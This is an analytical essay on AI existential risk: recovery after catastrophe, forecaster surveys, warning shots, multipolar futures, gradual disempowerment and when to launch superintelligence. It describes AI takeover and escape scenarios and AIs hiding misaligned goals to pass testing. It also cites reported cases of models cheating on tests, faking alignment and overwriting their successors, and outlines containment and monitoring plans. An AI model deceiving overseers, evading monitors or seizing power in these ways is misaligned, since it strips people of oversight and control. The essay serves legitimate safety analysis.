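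In the mildest of three cases, half the world's people die but buildings and the climate are unharmed. Rodriguez expects billions of survivors to live at first on food already in shops and warehouses. Once that food runs out, tens of millions could survive indefinitely by farming, hunting and gathering. Extinction is very unlikely in both this case and the second, in which 90 percent die and the climate cools severely. In the third, only 800,000 people are left, and Rodriguez considers extinction fairly unlikely but is less sure. Extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

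These estimates are low largely because the survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people were left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that every group died out would be about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45 percent, but Rodriguez doubts that groups that large would be so likely to die out.

The calculation assumes that the groups fail independently, but a nuclear winter would affect them all at once. According to climate and crop models, a war between the United States and Russia could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and reduce the calories from major crops by about 90 percent within three or four years. More than 5 billion people could starve. But the worst effects would last about a decade, and Australia and New Zealand would suffer much less than most countries.

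Survivors would also need skills that most people lack. Rodriguez mentions the Franklin expedition, whose well-equipped men died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez expects that more than 50 million of them could keep feeding themselves.

### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Rodriguez doesn't estimate the chance of permanent stagnation or a lasting dystopia, so these figures are about survival rather than recovery. Wiblin and Harris (2021) also discuss rebuilding in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, and report that as few as 300 survivors might be able to restore the population.

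A population of 300 growing by 1 percent a year would take about 1,700 years to reach today's 8 billion. Growth was far slower in early history. According to Bostrom, the world had about 5 million people 10,000 years ago and about 200 million by the year 1, which is growth of less than 0.05 percent a year. At that rate, the 300 would need about 37,000 years.

A slow recovery is a small loss in a future of a billion years, but it exposes people to natural dangers for longer. If the risk of natural extinction is 1 in 1,000 per century, Ord's upper limit, the total risk would be less than 2 percent over 1,700 years but about 31 percent over 37,000. The risk would probably be higher for a tiny population.

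History is only a partial guide. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, yet governments, churches and farms kept working, and the population recovered within a few centuries. The shortage of workers helped raise wages in England, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later tied peasants more tightly to the land. So survivors of the same disaster can end up more or less free, depending on who holds power afterwards.

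The Black Death did not bring down civilization everywhere. Bostrom points out that every historical collapse has been local, so other advanced societies could carry on. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such neighbors to learn from or trade with.

Survivors of a catastrophe might never industrialize again. Bostrom notes that someone could believe that if history were rerun, there would be no Industrial Revolution, only a trickle of inventions. The survivors would also find less coal and oil near the surface than people did in 1800. But they could salvage refined metal from the ruins and might still have books explaining electricity and vaccines. These considerations don't justify a figure like 95 percent.

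If people industrialized again after a catastrophe, they would face the problem of superintelligence again, perhaps thousands of years from now and without today's alignment research. We can't infer from the Black Death or crop models whether their odds would be better or worse than ours.

### Survivors with an opponent

An AI that caused a disaster might still be running afterwards, whereas plagues eventually end and soot falls from the sky. In 2025, RAND studied whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they set aside whether an AI would try and asked only whether it could succeed. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

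"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, although an AI could make Earth uninhabitable if it secretly had much stronger greenhouse gases mass-produced.

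Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its plans, and the ability to keep running without human support. The last also matters for recovery, because an AI that depended on human technicians and power stations would stop working if civilization collapsed, and the survivors could start again.

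The Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI that had taken control would have no need to hurry. It could have billions of years to kill the remaining people, or it could get some of them to kill the others. The survivors that RAND counts on might therefore never get a chance to rebuild. Rodriguez's calculation also relies on separate groups failing independently, which they would not do if an AI were searching for them.

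Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI has an even chance of stopping in the collapse, and that survivors have a 95 percent chance of rebuilding if it stops and none if it doesn't. Their chance of rebuilding is then 47.5 percent, and if they have an 80 percent chance of reaching a good end state after that, the overall chance is 38 percent. Because recovery depends on whether the AI keeps working, we can't judge whether an AI disaster is recoverable from the number of survivors alone. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly require that survivors keep or regain a working civilization, though not necessarily one like today's, and a meaningful say in its future.

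### Forecasts of catastrophe and of extinction

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. A catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent.

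Both groups therefore thought that humanity would survive most catastrophes. We can combine their forecasts with the invented recovery numbers to see how much of the danger to the long-run future comes from catastrophes that people survive. Subtracting the median forecast for extinction from the median for catastrophe gives a 14 percent chance of a survivable catastrophe for the experts and 8 percent for the superforecasters.

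| Overall chance of a good end state after a survivable catastrophe (invented) | Share of the long-run loss from survivable catastrophes, experts | Same share, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | about 10% | about 29% |
| 57% | about 40% | about 70% |

The rest of the loss comes from extinction. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures and expects a damaged world to handle superintelligence badly should therefore worry more about survivable catastrophes than about extinction, even if they care only about the distant future. Extinction should worry them more if they instead accept the experts' figures and expect the world to recover its old odds.

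The AI experts gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of extinction caused by AI, while the superforecasters gave about 2 percent and 0.4 percent. The tournament counted any population below 5,000 as extinct, but Wiblin and Harris report that a few hundred people might be enough to start again. Neither category singled out a future in which billions survive under the permanent control of an AI.

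The participants may not have been typical. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement. About half the experts dropped out, and few participants changed their minds.

The forecasts also predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate, which gives us little reason to prefer either group's view of 2100. Both groups had underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

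The Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel about AI in May and June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 2 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the forecast chance of such a catastrophe from any cause is 15 percent. Forecasters thought rapid progress was more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. These results do not include a forecast of extinction, so they can't be used to update the tournament's comparison.

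Some surveys don't separate recoverable catastrophes from extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks. The most severe category on its scale, which MIT FutureTech reproduces, covers both more than a million deaths and a threat to humanity's existence, so a disaster that killed two million people would get the same severity rating as one that killed everybody.

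### Whether accidents change the rules

The recovery example assumes that people learn from disasters and become more careful, and they may have a disaster to learn from. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster says 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to require protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

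Accidents have sometimes improved the odds of later success. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967. Engineers concluded that a damaged wire near a leaky cooling line probably started the fire, and that the pure oxygen in the cabin made it worse. NASA later sent seven missions to land on the moon, and six succeeded. Investigators also study every airplane crash in the United States in great detail, and fatal accidents there now happen less than once in 20 million flight hours.

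An accident can change safety rules without killing anyone. AI Impacts includes the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in a catalogue of past warning events. The plant released some radioactive gas and iodine, which did little harm, but American regulators later tightened operator training and emergency planning.

Much larger disasters have led to weaker responses. Before COVID, some biosecurity experts worried about laboratory leaks and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists still dispute whether a leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of this should have been enough to end the riskiest research, but in August 2025 that research was continuing largely unrestricted. The issue had also become more political, which may have made a ban harder.

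A shock can also produce a strong response to something other than its cause. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that some officials already wanted to do this and used the attacks as an excuse. They think politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for it.

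In these cases, what people did depended less on the number of deaths than on whether they could find the cause and had a response ready. AI developers are poorly equipped to find the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, because they can't trace the fault as NASA traced the wire.

International agreements may be harder to reach than national rules. The newsletter The Option Space treats the release of ChatGPT as a kind of early warning. The release helped start discussions and national AI strategies that still influence policy, but governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed only on non-binding declarations.

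If the disaster in the recovery example led to odds of 90 percent when people responded well and 60 percent when they did not, they would need to be about 81 percent likely to respond well to keep the overall chance at 80 percent. With a small accident, if civilization is certain to recover and ignoring the accident leaves the odds unchanged, any chance of a good response raises the overall odds. Small accidents are therefore more useful as warnings, although they are easier to ignore.

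### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. It said the methods were not new and that ordinary good security would stop nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The American government was also working on cybersecurity that autumn, though not necessarily because of the attacks.

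Some of its work began earlier. In August, *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) discussed how a new White House executive order on AI might change security standards and funding for essential services. On September 9, the FBI released a new cyber strategy. The bureau wanted organizations to fix security flaws continuously, starting with the riskiest, instead of once a quarter (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). Officials would have needed time to prepare both documents.

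The attacks also did not immediately persuade the president to regulate AI. In *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, Johnson (2026) describes how Trump defended his hands-off approach in September after a series of chaotic hacks by AI agents. By early October, the White House had set up an AI task force, but Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was not part of it.

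According to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked the administration for federal safety standards and independent tests of AI models. The tests would check, among other things, whether a model can escape the isolated environment in which its developers run it.

In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernize federal systems. The attacks may have prompted the effort, or it may have grown out of older worries about infrastructure. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony to two House subcommittees about three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage, Leiserson (2026) still saw a need for Congress to strengthen the country's institutions.

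Most of these measures concern computer security, not the pace of AI development, which Amodei wants legislation to limit. Better security might still improve the final odds a little by making it harder for a misaligned AI to break into other systems, though it would not give the AI better goals. The tests the senators want are more relevant to superintelligence, but a letter does not oblige anyone to carry them out.

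### An AI that gives no warning

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI capable of killing everyone would make a clumsy attempt first. As they put it, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Any AI disaster that people survived would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to create a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might say they had to build more capable AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

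The damage also may not grow in step with the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They list warnings that have already appeared, including models that cheated on programming problems, pretended to be aligned or tried to overwrite their successors. Most people were unconcerned, partly because the worst cases happened rarely and in artificial tests. People may dismiss each later attempt as old news until one succeeds.

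Bostrom describes a similar danger, which the geographer Jared Diamond calls "creeping normalcy". People may accept a change in many small steps that they would have fought had it come all at once. If AI systems become dangerous gradually, as Kraus thinks possible, people will have more chances to learn from weaker systems, but they may also get used to each new failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a warning could be useful. They imagine a careful international coalition that misjudges how fast an AI is improving and only just stops it from escaping. Such a group might understand what had gone wrong and be more careful next time. But Yudkowsky and Soares advise against waiting for a disaster, since a clear warning may never come.

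Governments may restrict AI before a recoverable catastrophe occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The same panel's answers imply only about a 31 percent chance of a major AI harm event by 2035. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this as a restriction on release because both models had already been released.

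## Whether power can stay divided among many AIs and states

Lists of possible outcomes that end in "superintelligence kills us" or "superintelligence serves us well" usually assume a single AI, or whoever controls it, will end up in charge. If several AIs and states shared power, people might flourish under some of them and suffer under others.

The usual reason to expect a single winner is that a small lead could grow. An AI that is good at AI research helps its owner build a better one, which speeds up the research again, while rivals fall further behind. As Bostrom (2005) notes in *What is a Singleton?*, an organization with a decisive lead could stop others from catching up. After that, the future would depend on the winner's goals, so a short list of outcomes would seem to cover everything.

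### The singleton hypothesis

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. In Bostrom's definition, it can prevent any threat to its rule, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten. Even a moral code could be a singleton if its followers favored one another so strongly that everyone had reason to join. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

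The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, which Bostrom thinks is more likely than not. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make a world order easier to enforce. A catastrophe could also build support for one, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

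The historical trend is less steady than this suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Its members also kept their own armies, so the UN is weak evidence that shared danger leads states to give up power. Bostrom himself notes that encryption could make central control harder, and that people might resist a singleton if it seemed more dangerous than the problems it would solve.

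A singleton could prevent arms races, but if it went bad, so would all of civilization. In a divided world, a badly run country may lose ground to its rivals. Its people can emigrate, and they can see from better-run countries what reform might achieve. A bad singleton would face none of these checks.

### How close the rivals are

A single winner is less likely if AI progress is slow, if rivals can copy the leader or stay close behind, and if defending is easier than attacking. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some evidence about whether rivals can copy the leader or stay close behind.

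*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. By Epoch AI's measure, the difference in capability was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

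Tests of hacking ability show a somewhat longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities in October. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, and open-weight models before it by six to ten. CAISI, an American government testing center, judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

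How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete about half the time. For proprietary models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the length doubled every month, the same lead would let them handle tasks 21 times as long. Rivals who are close enough to act as a check today might therefore be unable to do so if AI began to improve itself quickly.

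These comparisons mostly cover released models, so they would miss the lead of a company that kept its best model secret. Such a company would also give its rivals less to copy.

Copying spreads the means of attack as well as defense. GLM-5.3 built working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Epoch AI reports that the model did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

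An invented example shows why the balance between attack and defense matters. Suppose there are ten independent powers, each with a 20 percent chance of turning destructive. If each can defend itself against the others, ruin requires all ten to turn destructive, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. If any one can destroy the rest, the chance of ruin is 89 percent. A singleton with the same 20 percent chance would be far more dangerous than the ten powers in the first case and far safer than them in the second.

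### How long a divided world could last

A multipolar future is one in which no single actor holds decisive power. Someone who predicts one may mean that power will stay divided for good, that it will stay divided until a singleton forms, or that the rivalry will end in ruin. The singleton hypothesis implies that a multipolar world is only a stage, though possibly a long one. Division might instead last, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example of groups that permanently own different star systems.

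Suppose, using invented numbers, that a multipolar world has a 0.2 percent chance each year of becoming a singleton and a 0.1 percent chance of ending in ruin. It would last about 333 years on average and have a two-in-three chance of ending in a singleton. It would have a 79 percent chance of lasting another 80 years, so most people alive today would probably never see it end. It could last forever only if both yearly chances shrank fast enough, as in the earlier example of civilizations that keep collapsing and rebuilding.

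### Losing control without a takeover

Several writers describe how a multipolar world could end badly even if no AI defeated all its rivals. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano begins with companies and governments using AI to pursue goals they can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. AI finds ways to improve these numbers, some of them harmful. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it.

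At first, people notice such problems, choose better measures and forbid the worst tricks. Eventually the systems become too complicated for anyone to follow, so people need AI to make the corrections too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Some countries may slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

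This slow decline could become a sudden collapse. Some AIs might seek influence for its own sake, and they would do well in training because pleasing their developers is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behavior could favor the AIs that are best at appearing well behaved. Influence-seeking AIs would keep doing useful work until society depended on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off such a failure, and the AIs would still be there afterwards. Christiano warns that if people fix small failures well, they may never experience a medium-sized failure that persuades them to do more.

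In these stories, people could correct course until they had delegated too much. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compares the AIs to 100 billion employees to whom people have handed over their work. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The story begins with software that helps managers run their businesses. Companies that let it make more decisions grow faster, so the others have to copy them or lose customers. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another, in mining, construction and manufacturing, until they can operate without human workers. Critch calls this network the "production web".

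At first, people do very well, with cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so it is hard to convince a court that the companies are harming anyone. Regulators can't follow the transactions, which happen too fast and no longer use ordinary money. By the time people understand that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

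Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the new companies. It ends the same way each time, because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates more. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. So making one company's AI safe would not be enough. Governments would also have to reduce the pressure to compete before people depended on the production web. In the version with banks, officials who try to shut it down too late find that they would have to fight a civil war.

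The companies in the story use up the air their shareholders breathe because their AIs don't truly serve those shareholders. The AIs' real goals are whatever training happened to produce while it rewarded productive business practices. Even companies that did serve their shareholders might together cause damage that none of them wanted, as companies that pollute the same river do now.

### When institutions stop needing people

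Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that failure does not require any AI to disobey. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because these systems depend on people. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

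AI could remove this dependence one job at a time. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments funded by oil. If AI also ran the police and the army, protesters would have less hope of winning soldiers over. Kulveit and colleagues add that solving one problem can worsen another. For instance, if the state supported everyone who had lost their job to AI, people would have more money but would depend more on the state.

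People might not notice the change, because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy grew 120-fold (an invented figure) while workers' share of it fell from 60 to 1 percent. Workers would earn twice as much but have very little influence over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

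People have the best chance of preventing this while institutions still need them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing revenue from AI. They expect limits on AI's influence to delay the problem rather than solve it, since a country that gave up AI's economic benefits could fall behind the others. They say "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

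*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that this account leaves out organized resistance. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Those revolts had little lasting effect, but today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may organize better. American screenwriters have already gone on strike over rules for using AI. Resistance could slow or reverse the loss of influence in some countries while the loss continued in others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance could make protest much harder, so resistance has better prospects early than late.

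### Sudden disasters and accumulating ones

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the standard view the decisive hypothesis. It holds that a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

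Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven job losses, surveillance, disinformation and cyberattacks. An attack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, and because people no longer trust their governments or the news, they riot instead of cooperating. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

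Suppose a blackout becomes a collapse only if three independent safeguards all fail, such as backup power, emergency services and foreign aid. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, all three fail one time in a thousand. If earlier damage has raised each chance to 50 percent, all three fail one time in eight. With these invented numbers, the earlier damage makes the same blackout 125 times as likely to cause a collapse.

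Kasirzadeh gives less support for the claim that people could never recover. She answers the objection that they could by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilizations. This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. She also allows for partial recoveries on the way to the collapse, and each gives people a chance to repair the damage. She recommends that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share warnings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

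A decisive event can happen without a single winner. Critch describes a "flash war" in which two countries have promised to annihilate each other if attacked and rely on AI to detect attacks. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Keeping a human in charge of the response doesn't help if the human believes the false alarm. A slower war would leave more time to make peace.

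### Whether a balance of power would protect people

People might do better in a multipolar world than they do in these stories. They start out owning nearly all the land, factories and computer chips. If different people and states control different AIs, each has a reason to expose and resist any AI that tries to seize power. War destroys things that both sides want, so rivals have a reason to make deals.

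Even a weak party can get something in a peaceful deal if fighting it would destroy resources. As an invented example, suppose that humans and a group of AIs are in conflict over resources worth 100 units, that war would destroy 30 of them and leave the rest to the winner, and that humans have a 5 percent chance of winning. War would give the humans 3.5 units on average and the AIs 66.5, so both sides would prefer any peaceful deal that gives the humans between 3.5 and 33.5 units.

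If war would destroy only one unit, the range shrinks to between about 5 and 6 units. If humans had no chance of winning and the AIs would lose nothing by fighting them, the AIs would have no selfish reason to offer them anything. A deal people made while they were strong might not last, since the AIs could demand new terms as they became more powerful. Kulveit and colleagues propose giving people AI delegates to bargain for them, which could help if the delegates were loyal and the other side still had something to lose.

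A stable balance of power among AIs might also exclude people. In one of Critch's stories, three networks of automated factories avoid war by dividing the Earth into three sectors. They keep to the agreement while using up what humans need to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a more deliberate version of this danger, in which rival AIs side with one another against people.

Competition can also put careful actors at a disadvantage. If two countries' economies started out the same size, and the cautious country's grew by 3 percent a year while its reckless rival's grew by 10 percent, the cautious country's economy would be little more than a quarter the size of its rival's after 20 years. But Critch cites research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and airlines often lose customers after a crash. Competition is most likely to favor caution when the careless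 party suffers most of the harm.

Countries could protect careful competitors by agreeing on common rules and enforcing them. An agreement strong enough to stop every dangerous race might itself come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense. People who want to keep power divided therefore have to decide how to pool enough of it to stop the race without losing the checks that made a divided world attractive.

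### Mixed outcomes and the order of events

Adding "power stays divided" to a list of end states makes the list more complete, but no single value fits the new entry, because it covers worlds of free and peaceful countries, worlds in which AI companies slowly crowd people out, and worlds with some of both.

The order of events matters too. Automating an army is more dangerous if the country's citizens have not yet secured control over it, because they may never get another chance. Likewise, cheap AI-designed attacks do less damage if software companies have already learned to deliver fixes quickly.

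Even if a singleton eventually replaces the divided world, earlier events can determine which singleton it is. Suppose powers under which people flourish control 80 percent of the world's resources and a tyranny controls the rest. Each percent is worth one unit of value under the former and nothing under the tyranny. If power stays divided this way, the future is worth 80 units. If one power eventually takes over, and each power's chance of winning equals its share of resources, there is an 80 percent chance of a future worth 100 units and a 20 percent chance of a future worth nothing. In either case, a policy that moved another 10 percent of the world's resources out of the tyranny's control would add 10 units of expected value.

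## Whether extra time lowers the risk

Waiting makes sense for as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch faster than other dangers build up. How long that lasts depends on what people do with the time and on whether they can delay superintelligence without creating new dangers.

### When to stop waiting

Let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence now would cause an existential catastrophe, and *h* the background hazard, the yearly chance that something else ruins civilization first. If *p*′ is the rate at which the launch risk changes (negative when it is falling), people should wait until

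−*p*′/(1 − *p*) = *h*

The left side is the yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch, as a proportion of that chance. If the background hazard is 1 percent, people should wait while another year would raise the chance by 3 percent of its present level, and launch when that gain has shrunk to 1 percent. The rule comes from maximizing e^(−*ht*)(1 − *p*), the chance that civilization survives *t* years and then launches safely. Bostrom credits it to Binder's 2021 model, which assumes that a successful launch ends the background hazard.

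Suppose the launch risk starts at 30 percent and falls continuously at a rate of 10 percent a year, so that it is 27 percent after one year and 11 percent after ten. If other existential risks add up to 0.2 percent a year, the best wait is about 27 years, by which time the launch risk is 2 percent. Civilization then has a 93 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 70 percent if it launches today.

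Someone who cares only about people now alive also has to count ordinary deaths. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, the best wait drops to about four years and the risk at launch is 20 percent. This ignores the value of the years people live before the launch, but counting them would lengthen the wait by only three or four months.

The next table gives the best wait for several rates of safety progress, with the overall chance of success in brackets.

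| Yearly fall in launch risk (invented) | Background hazard 0.2% | Background hazard 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now (70%) | Launch now (70%) |
| 1% | 59 years (74%) | Launch now (70%) |
| 10% | 27 years (93%) | 4.1 years (72%) |
| 50% | 8.6 years (98%) | 3.7 years (87%) |

In the top row, the launch risk stays constant, so waiting gains nothing and adds the background hazard every year. But very little progress is enough to justify some delay. With a background hazard of 0.2 percent a year, a short wait is worthwhile if the launch risk falls by more than about half a percent of its level each year.

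The background hazard adds up while people wait, whereas the launch risk comes from the transition itself and depends on how well they have prepared.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the risk that waiting would remove with the risk it would add. It starts from a 50 percent chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, and a guess that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. Its figures for other dangers come from Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all other natural risks. Together these come to roughly 0.003 percent a year, so a year of research would remove about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting would add.

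New technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. Synthetic biology might one day allow almost anyone to cause an existential catastrophe, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent this. On the 2022 estimates, this would justify speeding up only if such dangers added more than about one percentage point of risk a year. But that comparison depends on the estimate of safety progress, which is a guess.

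### What makes the risk fall

Extra time doesn't make AI safer unless somebody uses it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses three influences on the rate of progress in safety research. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, which slows later progress. The number of researchers grows, which speeds progress up, although large fields can become less productive per person. And as superintelligence gets closer, researchers can be more confident that the systems they study resemble it. The paper's guess is that these effects roughly balance, giving steady progress over about 50 years.

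Adding more people can't make some of the work go much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2040*, gives several reasons in a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize. A capable AI that knew its goals were unacceptable might hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on testing to find each fault and then fix it. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Safety measures may also lengthen training. Kokotajlo expects all this to take more than a year, and doubts that even a decade would be enough if humans did all the research.

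He is more hopeful about getting help from AI. He thinks a billion AI researchers of human ability, working at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. But the AIs would have to be honest, and making them honest is part of the problem they are supposed to solve.

The plan in *AI 2040* is to get useful work out of AIs before anyone can fully trust them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, describes the precautions. The AIs would work in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also build some deliberately misaligned systems under strict controls, to check that AIs of that ability could not escape. None of this would contain a true superintelligence,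 so the plan requires developers to stop at about the level of the best human experts while the research continues.

If such an arrangement worked, a year at that stage could be worth far more than a year today. In the earlier example, the launch risk is 30 percent and an ordinary year of research reduces it to 27 percent. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, one year would reduce it to 11 percent.

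AI that speeds up safety research would also speed up work on making AI more capable. If both kinds of research went ten times as fast, developers would reach superintelligence in a tenth of the time, having done no more safety research than before. The extra speed helps only if developers hold back capabilities while safety work continues, or direct more of the AI labor towards safety.

People might also remain a bottleneck. If AI did four-fifths of the research ten times as fast but humans still did the rest at their old speed, the whole process would be only about 3.6 times as fast. The part left to humans could easily include checking whether an AI's alignment proposal is sound.

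A delay today is still useful if it lets the field grow before the critical stage, since it takes years to train researchers and for governments to set up inspection. But an extra year would usually be more useful late, when researchers have advanced systems to study and can still keep them under control. This is why Bostrom prefers a pause shortly before launch.

### How well alignment research is going

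Results from 2026 give some support to both optimists and pessimists about the rate of progress. In May, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al.) reported that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. Training older versions of Anthropic's Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it but not their behavior in separate audits. A good score can therefore mean that a model has learned something general or that it has learned the test, and developers need other checks to tell which.

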